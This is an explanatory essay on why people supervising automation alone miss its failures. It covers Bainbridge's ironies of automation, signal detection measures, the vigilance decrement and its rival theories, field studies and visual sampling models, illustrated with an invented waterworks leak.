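# Why a person supervising automation alone misses its failures: vigilance, complacency and perceptual shortcuts

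## What is asked of a person who supervises automation alone?

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Operators of power stations and chemical plants do this work, as do pilots flying on autopilot, people who monitor drones, and drivers who must keep watching the road while their cars steer and hold their speed. The machines seldom fail, and when one does, the person supervising it sometimes notices too late or not at all. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have been trying to explain this since the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes how British airborne radar observers in that war missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory.

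Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term "supervisory control" by comparing the operator to a manager with a staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control a computer takes the staff's role, so the operator sees the plant only through the computer and cannot follow everything that happens inside it. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

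Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's job into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. Supervisors miss failures during monitoring and diagnosis.

In an invented example, an operator at a waterworks monitors a controller on a night shift. The controller keeps a tank filled to 3 metres by speeding up or slowing down a pump. At two in the morning, the pipe between the pump and the tank begins to leak. The controller speeds up the pump, so the level stays at 3 metres. For the next forty minutes, the only sign of the leak on the screen is the pump speed, which rises slowly from 60% to 100%. After that, the pump can't run any faster, and the tank starts to drain.

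The operator has to look at the pump speed, although on every ordinary night the tank level is the number that matters. They then have to notice that 75% is odd for that hour, understand why, and act while there is still water in the tank. Understanding why is hard because a worn pump or a late surge in demand would also push the speed up. A slip at any step will look much the same the next morning ("the operator missed the leak"), but failing to look and failing to understand need different remedies. A colleague in the room might catch either mistake. The lone operator has only the alarms, and an alarm on the tank level will not sound until the forty minutes have passed.

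Researchers often describe what the operator needs as situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* reports that these three levels, defined by Mica Endsley, remain the dominant framework from aviation to healthcare. At the waterworks, the first level is reading 75%, the second is realising that water is escaping, and the third is working out that the pump will hit its limit at about twenty to three. The term describes what somebody knows at a given moment, so saying that an operator "lost situation awareness" restates the miss without explaining how it happened.

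### Bainbridge's argument

In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy gave the engineers' usual reason for keeping a person to supervise automation. They said people coped with non-routine trouble far better than any computer-based controller, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for it. A year earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why that reasoning undermines itself. She used "irony" for an arrangement that produces the opposite of what one would expect from it. The paper is mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

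Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate whatever can be automated and leave the operator with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

When an operator has to take over from the automation, something is probably wrong with the process itself, so the usual actions may not work. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But the automation has been doing the routine work that kept the operator in practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Hand skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may now perform like a beginner. Such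 an operator also struggles to tell whether an oscillation comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need a sense of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to pick it up, but somebody who has to step in within a minute doesn't have time to do that.

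Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the basic monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer is also there because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person would, so the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no clear basis for doing so if human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

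The leak at the waterworks illustrates another of her points, that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She wanted the failures of automatic systems to be obvious.

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own, and one premise of its argument goes further than the evidence. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the accuracy of detection in Mackworth's studies fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, which is a real loss but far from "impossible". The broader claim has better support. Strauch's 2017 tribute to the paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. But returning to manual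 control doesn't always help. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better overall performance on a single control loop, while an autopilot gave better performance in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator.

Later researchers called part of this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes operators who, after monitoring a system for a while, struggle to understand it or take back manual control when it malfunctions. The paper links this problem to mind wandering, when operators' thoughts drift to things unrelated to the task.

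Recent work extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers studies that link sustained AI use to fading skills and weaker critical thinking, and adds that some users may never build the expertise that oversight requires. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating work that an AI has produced, where a user can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details. A reviewer can usually stop and reread a finished document, but an operator cannot pause a draining tank, so findings from one kind of supervision may not fully apply to the other.

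### How to measure a miss

Signal detection theory measures an operator's performance by both the share of faults caught and how often the operator reports a fault when nothing is wrong. The share of faults caught is misleading on its own, because an operator who reports a fault at every check will catch them all.

| | Operator reports a fault | Operator reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | Hit | Miss |
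| No fault | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of checks with a fault present at which the operator reports a fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks with no fault present at which the operator reports one.

Behind the table lies a simple picture of the observer. Each check yields some amount of evidence, in this case a feeling of how odd the pump speed looks. That feeling varies from one check to the next, even when the plant is in the same state, but on average it is stronger when there is a fault. The observer reports a fault whenever it passes a certain threshold. A miss can then arise in two ways: faults may feel too much like normal running, or the threshold may sit too high. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", captures how well an observer tells signals from non-signals, whatever their readiness to say yes. The criterion, c, captures how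 much evidence the observer demands before reporting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The position is the point with that proportion of the curve's area to its left. For 84%, z is about 1, or one standard deviation above the peak. For 16%, z is about −1, and for 50% it is 0, the peak itself.

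An operator with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of 1 − (−1), or about 2, and a c of −0.5 × (1 − 1), or 0. A d' of 0 would mean that the operator could not tell faults from normal running. A c of 0 means that the operator has no bias for or against reporting a fault; a positive c means reluctance to report, and a negative c means eagerness.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
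|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Eager | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced, but skips every second check | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The eager observer's figures come from the worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov, and the other rows apply the same formulas to invented figures. The first three observers are equally good at telling a fault from normal running, yet one misses half the faults and another 7%.

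Reluctance to report a fault can be sensible when faults are rare. Suppose the operator makes 1,000 checks and a fault is present at just one of them. The balanced observer will raise about 160 false alarms and the reluctant one about 23. Few people would keep calling out a repair crew 160 times for one leak. Demanding more evidence reduces the false alarms, but it also makes the operator more likely to miss the real fault.

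The person in the last row judges exactly as the balanced observer does, but looks only half the time and reports nothing at the skipped checks. This halves both rates, so the operator appears less perceptive and more cautious, even though only how often they look has changed. An experiment could detect the difference if it tracked eye movements as well as button presses, but not from button presses alone.

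The formula for d' also has technical limits. It separates sensitivity from criterion cleanly only if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width with and without a signal, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this can't be tested in a task with yes-or-no answers. The formula also needs finite z-scores, which rates of 0% and 100% don't have. If a waterworks has one leak in five years, its operator's hit rate will be one or the other. In practice, d' is therefore a laboratory measure, taken from experiments in which signals are far more frequent than failures in a working plant.

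### Shortcuts and the rival explanations

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, like an operator who stops looking at the pump speed because the controller has always worked. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, like an operator who sees the speed at 90% but investigates no further because the status line reads "system normal". The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

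"Perceptual shortcut", which is not a standard technical term, here means any habit of looking or recognising that replaces full inspection, such as checking only where one expects trouble. An operator takes a shortcut by glancing at the tank level and inferring that the pump must be fine, or by recognising a screen as "the usual picture" without reading the figures. Everyone who monitors a complicated system does something like this, because nobody can inspect everything all the time, and it mostly works. Taking a shortcut does not imply too much faith in the machine, since an operator could thoroughly distrust the controller and still look for trouble in the wrong place.

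The claim to test is that missed failures come from such shortcuts. It has four main rivals:

- Fatigue. The operator is tired, and people monitor worse after disrupted sleep.
- Overload. There is too much else to do. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer came on top.
- Poor displays. The evidence is hard to see, or scattered across several screens. An interface that is ideal for normal running can hide the start of something abnormal.
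- Poor management. Somebody decided that one person should watch all night, with no practice at manual control and no relief.

The last two move the fault away from the operator altogether, as some earlier researchers did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, findings of operator error led to calls for removing operators from such systems. Strauch credits the engineer Jens Rasmussen and the sociologist Charles Perrow with being among the first to recognise that accidents of this kind resulted from the systems people had to work with, not from "bad" operators. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that their own field's standard remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) can enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

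These explanations predict different patterns of misses. If shortcuts are the cause, misses should cluster where operators don't expect trouble, even among rested people with little else to do. If fatigue is the cause, misses should increase with sleep loss, both where operators expect trouble and where they don't. If the display is the cause, the same operator should catch the same fault on a better screen. Management is the hardest explanation to test because it works through the other three. For example, a bad roster makes people tired, and thin staffing overloads them.

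Overload and shortcuts are also hard to distinguish. The 2010 review found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and a busy operator who checks only the tank level is both overloaded and taking a shortcut. A useful test is to take the other work away. The load was causing the habit if the operator goes back to checking the pump speed, but overload cannot be the reason if the pump speed still goes unread on a quiet night.

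## Why does detection get worse the longer someone watches?

In Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, reported in 1948, the observer's only task was to watch a black pointer move round a blank white face and press a key whenever it made a double jump. The pointer normally advanced 0.3 inches every second, but occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches. The clock represented a wartime radar screen, as See (2014) explains in *Vigilance*, a review for organisations that post sentries.

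The main session lasted two hours. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, reports 12 signals every 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 every half hour. At either rate, at most one movement in a hundred was a double jump.

Detections dropped by the roughly 10% already mentioned from the first half-hour to the second, then fell more slowly until the end. The size of the drop varies considerably between laboratories. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fall from nearly 85% to about 75%. In the other two, they fall from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

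People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In a 1974 analysis cited by See, Teichner found that the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. McCormack found in 1958 that people also responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on.

The clock had only one pointer, so the perceptual shortcut of checking only where one expects trouble can't explain why observers missed more of the double jumps as the watch went on. They could still have missed jumps by looking away, or by looking without taking anything in.

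### Two ways for hits to fall, and a third that looks like both

Suppose the waterworks operator starts a watch with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. An hour later the hit rate is 69%. The false-alarm rate at that point can indicate whether d', c or both may have changed.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
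| Later, demanding more evidence | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, telling faults from normal running less well | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, not attending at 18% of checks | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

For a hit rate of 69%, z is about 0.5. If false alarms have dropped to 7%, where z is about −1.5, then d' is 0.5 − (−1.5), or 2, the same as at the start, while c has risen to −0.5 × (0.5 − 1.5), or 0.5. The operator can tell a leak from normal running as well as before but has become less willing to report one. If false alarms have stayed at 16%, where z is about −1, then d' is 0.5 − (−1), or 1.5, and the operator has become worse at telling the two apart.

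In that case, c rises slightly because the formula measures it from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint moves as the curve for faults shifts towards the curve for normal running. The operator hasn't become more cautious, because their threshold has stayed in the same place relative to normal running, which is why the false alarms haven't changed.

The last row shows a milder case of the operator who skips every second check. This operator has stopped paying attention at about one check in six, and the figures again look like a mixture of duller perception and greater caution. Jerison and Pickett raised the possibility of such inattention in 1963, when they wrote that their laboratory was studying observers' decisions about whether to attend to the display at all.

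Until the early 1960s most researchers only counted hits. At a symposium in 1961 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory and said he strongly suspected that the decrement came from the criterion, not from sensitivity (d'). Two experimental papers in 1963 reported conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but their observers had not shown a drop in detections to explain. J. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused, and found that d' fell. It fell even under forced choice, where the observer must pick one of the alternatives on offer, so reluctance to report cannot lower the score.

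By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed several dozen such experiments. Observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion as the watch went on, and this often accounted for the whole decrement. Statistically significant drops in d' were about 20%.

### When sensitivity does fall

J. Mackworth found in 1965 that observers watching for brighter flashes among ordinary ones lost sensitivity (d') over the watch if the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not if they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman's 1979 paper added memory to the explanation. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he sorted earlier experiments by several features and found that sensitivity fell only where events came quickly and the task was what he called successive, meaning that the observer had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. In a simultaneous task, each event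 contains everything needed for the judgement.

He then tested the idea with sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside the burst. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one or two signals a minute, for three 15-minute blocks. After every sound, listeners rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

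Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if everyone became more cautious. Sensitivity (d') declined only in the fast successive task. In an experiment with lights, sensitivity also fell when observers had to notice that both lights in a pair were slightly dimmer than usual, but not when they had to notice that one light was dimmer than its neighbour or had a small circle in the middle.

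In 1995 See and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that made losses of sensitivity look much more common. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they subtracted the sensitivity score in the last period of the watch from the score in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Because of the division, these figures are not in units of d'. One condition had an effect near 5, which raises the mean, so the median is the better guide to a typical result.

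Memory and speed still mattered, but in a more complicated way than Parasuraman had proposed. For successive judgements about physical qualities such as brightness, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgements about symbols such as digits, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. For successive judgements about symbols and simultaneous judgements about physical qualities, a faster rate slightly reduced the effect.

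The operator at the waterworks has to compare the pump speed with a remembered figure for that time of night, so the task loads memory. But the speed creeps up over forty minutes, which is very different from hearing thirty tones a minute. Parasuraman's results suggest that the operator would grow more cautious about reporting a change but lose little of the ability to tell 75% from the usual reading.

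### Are the losses of sensitivity real?

Critics have since questioned how much of the 1995 result reflects perception. Observers in many vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms, and perceptual sensitivity can't be estimated reliably when the false-alarm rate is close to zero.

In a ten-minute period with 190 harmless events and a handful of signals, an observer who catches 84% of the signals and makes about one false alarm has a d' of roughly 3.5. If this observer becomes stricter and nothing else changes, so that hits fall to 69%, false alarms should fall to about one in every four periods. The experimenter will then count none in most periods. Since z has no finite value at 0%, the experimenter has to replace the zero, commonly with half a false alarm. An observer who makes no false alarms in either period gets the same substitute both times, so only the hit rate can change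 the result. The fall from 84% to 69% then lowers the measured d' by 0.5, although only the criterion has changed.

Swets and Kristofferson recognized this danger in 1970 and advised researchers to use weaker signals, with a d' between 1 and 2, and to aim for false-alarm rates above about 2%.

The artefact can't explain all of these losses. Parasuraman's sound experiment used confidence ratings, which also captured degrees of doubt, so it did not depend on a few outright false alarms. J. Mackworth and Taylor had plenty of false alarms in most of their conditions, and found losses under forced choice too. Lapses of attention are harder to rule out, because someone who isn't attending will also guess badly under forced choice. But lapses alone should have lowered d' in all of Parasuraman's conditions, unless people lapsed mainly when the sounds were fast and memory was under load. The losses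 in fast, memory-heavy tasks are therefore probably real, but the average from the 1995 meta-analysis is best read as an upper estimate.

### Drowsiness and expectation

The simplest explanation of the decrement is that a dull watch makes people drowsy. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the MITRE Corporation, lists the evidence for Welford's 1981 version of this theory. People whose bodies show less arousal detect fewer signals. Caffeine, nicotine and loud noise reduce the decrement, and people keep watch better under threat of electric shock. But the theory doesn't easily explain why newly trained operators decline much more than experienced ones, since the new operators seem to be keener and more aroused.

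Expectation better explains why novices' detection declines. Trainers pack many signals into a short time so that trainees learn what to look for. Signals are rare on a real watch, and as operators learn this, they report them less readily. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" in which a cautious observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are even rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. Researchers reduced the decline in new operators by including fewer signals in their training, as the theory predicts.

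If this is right, part of the decrement reflects learning rather than deterioration. Someone who starts out too ready to report a signal learns to use a more sensible criterion, which lowers their hit rate. Expectation can't explain a decline in d' itself, though.

### Depletion or withdrawal?

The American psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that watching is hard work. In their resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply that the task uses up faster than the brain can restore it, so less is left as the watch goes on. The theory explains why detection should get worse when events come faster or the task loads memory. See, who considers it the best supported of about a dozen theories, adds that changes in the brain's blood flow and metabolism have tracked the decline in detection. She concedes that the physical basis of these resources remains unclear.

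Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 1997, that repetitive watching demands too little. They argued that responses become routine, attention withdraws from the task, and the observer carries on mindlessly. To encourage this state, they reversed the usual task, so that people pressed a key for every ordinary event and held back when a signal appeared. People who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life did worse, as one would expect if absent-mindedness causes the misses.

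Grier, Warm and colleagues directly tested whether people fail because they have stopped trying in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). If so, people should find the watch easy, and Robertson's version should feel easier than the standard one.

Sixty-four students played quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a large green dot with a small dot on either side appeared for a fifth of a second, representing a part. In a damaged part, one small dot was 1.5 cm from the centre instead of 1 cm. One part in twenty was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half pressed it for good ones. Some students rated their mental workload afterwards on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100, while the rest answered a questionnaire about stress before and after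 the task.

Detections fell in both groups. Time on watch accounted for about 10% of the variation in detection scores in the standard version (ω² = 0.10) and about 1% in Robertson's. The two groups rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale and far above the ratings from other students who sorted playing cards. Both groups finished distressed and disengaged. Worries about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm to 0.56 above it. Grier and colleagues concluded that people on watch are working hard and running short of attention, rather than being mindless.

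The ratings do contradict the idea that watching feels effortless, but they support the rest of the conclusion less well. The students rated workload only once, at the end, so someone who kept drifting off and having to refocus could have called the job exhausting. Worry about one's performance is also a natural response to noticing one's own lapses, and low engagement is close to what Robertson had in mind. The card-sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for fifty, so some of the gap in workload and distress may reflect the length of the session.

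Resource theory also struggles to explain how quickly people recover. In one of Mackworth's conditions, observers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and Shalev reports that their performance improved sharply when it arrived. A short call can't restore resources that an hour's work has used up. It may have persuaded people to draw on a reserve, but then their resources had not run out, and the theory would have to explain why they had been holding back. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, list rapid recovery and the early onset of the decrement among the observations that resource theory does not fully explain. They also object to the mindlessness theory, because detection declines even in complex, engaging tasks that don't easily become routine.

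Two other theories attribute the decrement to how people direct their attention. Thomson and colleagues suggested that the capacity to attend stays about the same, but people become less able to keep their attention on the task, so other thoughts intrude. That would connect the decrement with the mind wandering that Gouraud and colleagues linked to poor takeovers from automation. Kurzban and colleagues proposed an opportunity-cost model, in which the mind keeps comparing the value of the present task with that of whatever else it could be doing. Under this model, people watching a blank clock face for an hour lose focus because almost any other activity seems more attractive.

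The opportunity-cost model plausibly explains the effect of the telephone call, which made watching seem worthwhile again. As Sharpe and Tyndall describe the model, some shifting of attention is inevitable even when a lot depends on the task, so higher stakes should reduce the drifting but not end it. That fits the wartime radar observers, whose detections fell even though they had strong reasons to care. It also fits the literature reviewed in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026), which supports a real but modest effect of motivation. The model is hard to test, though, unless someone can specify in advance how much a given incentive should help.

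### What the eyes do

Most experiments cannot separate these theories because a longer watch makes people both sleepier and more bored. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised an autopilot on a simplified cockpit display, where altitude, speed, heading and flap position fluctuated constantly. Occasionally, the autopilot changed one of them by a larger amount for three seconds. Participants had to spot the change, recall the previous one and judge whether both went in the same direction. If the directions matched, the autopilot had acted correctly.

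The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that longer waits would cause disengagement, where people put less attention into the task, and that vigilance would decline over the session of about 90 minutes. Cameras recorded participants' eyes during the four seconds before each change, when there was nothing new to see.

People responded more slowly after a long wait, and before those slower responses they had moved their eyes less and rested them longer on each spot. In the fitted model, they made about a tenth fewer eye movements after the longest wait than after the shortest. As the session went on, the number of eye movements did not change, but people rested their eyes on each spot for less time. They also blinked about 60% more in the last tenth of the session than in the first, and their blinks lasted longer. Their eyelids seemed to droop too, but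 that finding became uncertain once the model allowed for differences between individuals.

Two separate processes seem to be involved, one that can come and go within a minute and a half and another that builds over an hour. If so, the theories may not conflict. Drowsiness would fit the slow process, and drifting attention or opportunity cost would fit the quick one. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that no single theory would cover all the facts about vigilance.

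The experiment had twelve participants, so its results can only suggest this. They also provide little evidence about missed failures. Accuracy stayed at about 90% however long people had waited or worked, but Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which a participant gave no answer, roughly one in ten, which are the most like an operator overlooking a fault. The eye measurements were also weak predictors of any single response. A computer model that used them to predict whether the next answer would be fast or slow was right at best 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

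### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Vigilance experiments typically use faint signals on a plain display, and nothing the observer does affects when the next signal comes. Few control rooms are like that. Experienced operators know where trouble tends to start, they have other things to do, and they can act on what they find. Critics have argued for decades that detection declines less, or not at all, under those conditions.

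Some good evidence supports their view. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal. The decrement was small or absent over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. In a simulation of drone operations, the decrement disappeared when participants could destroy the threats they spotted. But complexity alone does not always prevent a decrement. Jerison gave observers three displays to watch at once and found that detection began to decline from the first signal.

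A study of the North American air defence system, NORAD, tested detection in conditions closer to real work. Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft into the live picture that operators were using to identify traffic entering Canadian airspace. Detection did not decline with time on task overall, only on the midnight shift. See treats this as consistent with the laboratory findings, but it supports the critics at least as well, because trained people working on a real system showed no decrement by day. The night-time result suggests that the decline came from a combination of long watching and being awake at night.

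Other trained observers have not done as well. When Donald and Donald asked 42 working security-camera operators to watch 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants, about 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Van Leeuwen and colleagues put 30 ships' officers through eight days of watches in a bridge simulator, four hours on and eight off. The officers reacted more slowly and had more lapses on a vigilance test after each watch than before it. Because this test was separate from the watch itself, the study showed that officers finished less alert but did not show that they missed more ships.

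In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones, checking an automated system's recommendations while also handling radio messages and status lights. Their harder task was to confirm whether the system had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. When the system was right 60% of the time, the students' accuracy stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, then declined over the next hour. Compared with the first 15-minute block, it was 0.62 standard deviations lower in the fourth block and 1.99 lower in the seventh. When the system was right about 87% of the time, the decline was shorter and reached at most 1.02 standard deviations. On an easier task, counting green diamonds, accuracy fluctuated early on and mostly recovered.

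So a richer task delayed the decrement without preventing it. Two other findings are hard to explain with resource theory. Participants rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, and their accuracy on the tank task recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Depleted resources should not recover just because the end is near. Slow depletion masked by a final burst of effort could still produce the same pattern, though. The participants were students, so the simulation doesn't show how experienced drone crews would have done.

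Studies of lifeguards come closer to answering that. Sharpe and Tyndall report that even highly trained lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes of continuous watching. Sharpe and colleagues found the earliest declines at five minutes. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers all affected the decline but never eliminated it. Sharpe also led lifeguard experiments that the earlier commentary cites, so results from another group would be especially valuable.

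The 2026 paper also cites a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguard work in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes, often with effect sizes above 0.70. These effect sizes are partial eta squared, which compares the effect of time only with the leftover error, after setting aside other sources of variation such as steady differences between people. They therefore don't support Sharpe and colleagues' conclusion that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. The same statistic was 0.18 for the tank task in the drone simulation, so quoting any one number as the size of the decrement would be misleading.

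Research on air traffic control leaves much unknown about ordinary shifts. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most with 10 to 30 participants and 22 with professional controllers. Controllers disengaged when traffic was too light and lost precision when it was too heavy. Time at the position, the hour of the day, the workload and how passive automation had made the job all mattered, and none acted independently.

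Aich and colleagues also explain why the argument about detection in the field has lasted so long. Laboratory researchers can plot detections against time because they know when every signal appeared. When a controller's attention slips at work, the logs and radio recordings don't show when it happened, so an investigator looking into a near miss cannot determine where the controller's attention was in the seconds before it.

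## Which perceptual shortcuts do monitors use, and what do they miss?

In the 1950s and 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders filmed people's eyes as they watched a bank of dials. He then compared their glances with those of an ideal observer.

### Looking where change is expected

Senders's participants watched four or six dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, and pressed a button whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials differed in bandwidth, the highest frequency in the pointer's movement, so a dial with a high bandwidth changed quickly (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020, *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*). In the six-dial version, the slowest dial had a bandwidth of 0.03 cycles per second and the fastest 0.48.

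Senders used the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out how often each dial needed a glance. The theorem states that someone who samples a signal at more than twice its bandwidth can reconstruct all of it. An ideal observer would therefore look at the fastest dial about once a second and at the slowest about once every 17 seconds.

With four dials, Senders's five participants came close to the ideal rate of twice the bandwidth, looking at each dial at about 2.44 times its bandwidth. In a later replication with six dials, 86 people strayed further from the ideal. Their glances per second at each dial were about 0.64 times its bandwidth, plus 0.20. They therefore looked at the fastest dial once every two seconds, half the ideal rate, and at the slowest once every four or five seconds, over three times the ideal rate.

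The participants could not have kept up with the six ideal glance rates, which add up to 2.4 glances a second and leave 0.42 seconds for each glance, including eye movements. Their actual glances lasted from about 0.39 seconds on the slowest dial to 0.59 on the fastest. They were bound to miss some crossings, but those who better matched their glances to the dials caught more crossings (r = 0.78).

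Senders compared monitoring dials to reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. A sensible reader looks up sooner if the infant was near the edge at the last glance, was heading towards it, or is generally energetic. In the replication, people likewise looked more at dials that were close to the limit, moving quickly at that moment, or fast overall.

Christopher Wickens, an American engineering psychologist, later combined this idea with three others in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, write it as:

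P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the likelihood that the viewer will look at an area of interest, such as one instrument. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of that area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property influences the viewer.

- Salience (S) is how strongly something catches the eye. A flashing warning has a lot of it.
- Effort (EF) is how far the eyes or head must move. It has a minus sign because pilots look less at an overhead panel than at an instrument straight ahead.
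- Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects new information in that place, and modellers use bandwidth to estimate it. In turbulence, the horizon line on a light aircraft's display rocks constantly and scores high. During a steady descent the altimeter scores low, because the pilot already knows what it will show next.
- Value (V) is the importance of the information, or the cost of missing it. Airspeed, which helps a pilot avoid a stall, has more value than the position of the next waypoint.

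Gore and colleagues calculate value from the viewer's tasks. In their example, avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8, and keeping to a speed and heading has a weight of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.5. The main flight display has a value of only 0.08.

For the waterworks operator, the pump speed scores low on almost every factor in the model. It doesn't flash, it seldom does anything surprising, and the tank level seems to matter more. The model therefore predicts that even a rested operator with nothing else to do will rarely look at it. This shortcut leads people to miss faults that first show up in a reading that has always behaved as expected.

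In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict whether pilots would notice unexpected events, and checked it against 25 simulator studies. Predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73. For six conditions examined individually, the predictions were within 14% of the actual figures. Six conditions aren't many, and the model's own developers ran the test, but predicting misses is harder than predicting where people look.

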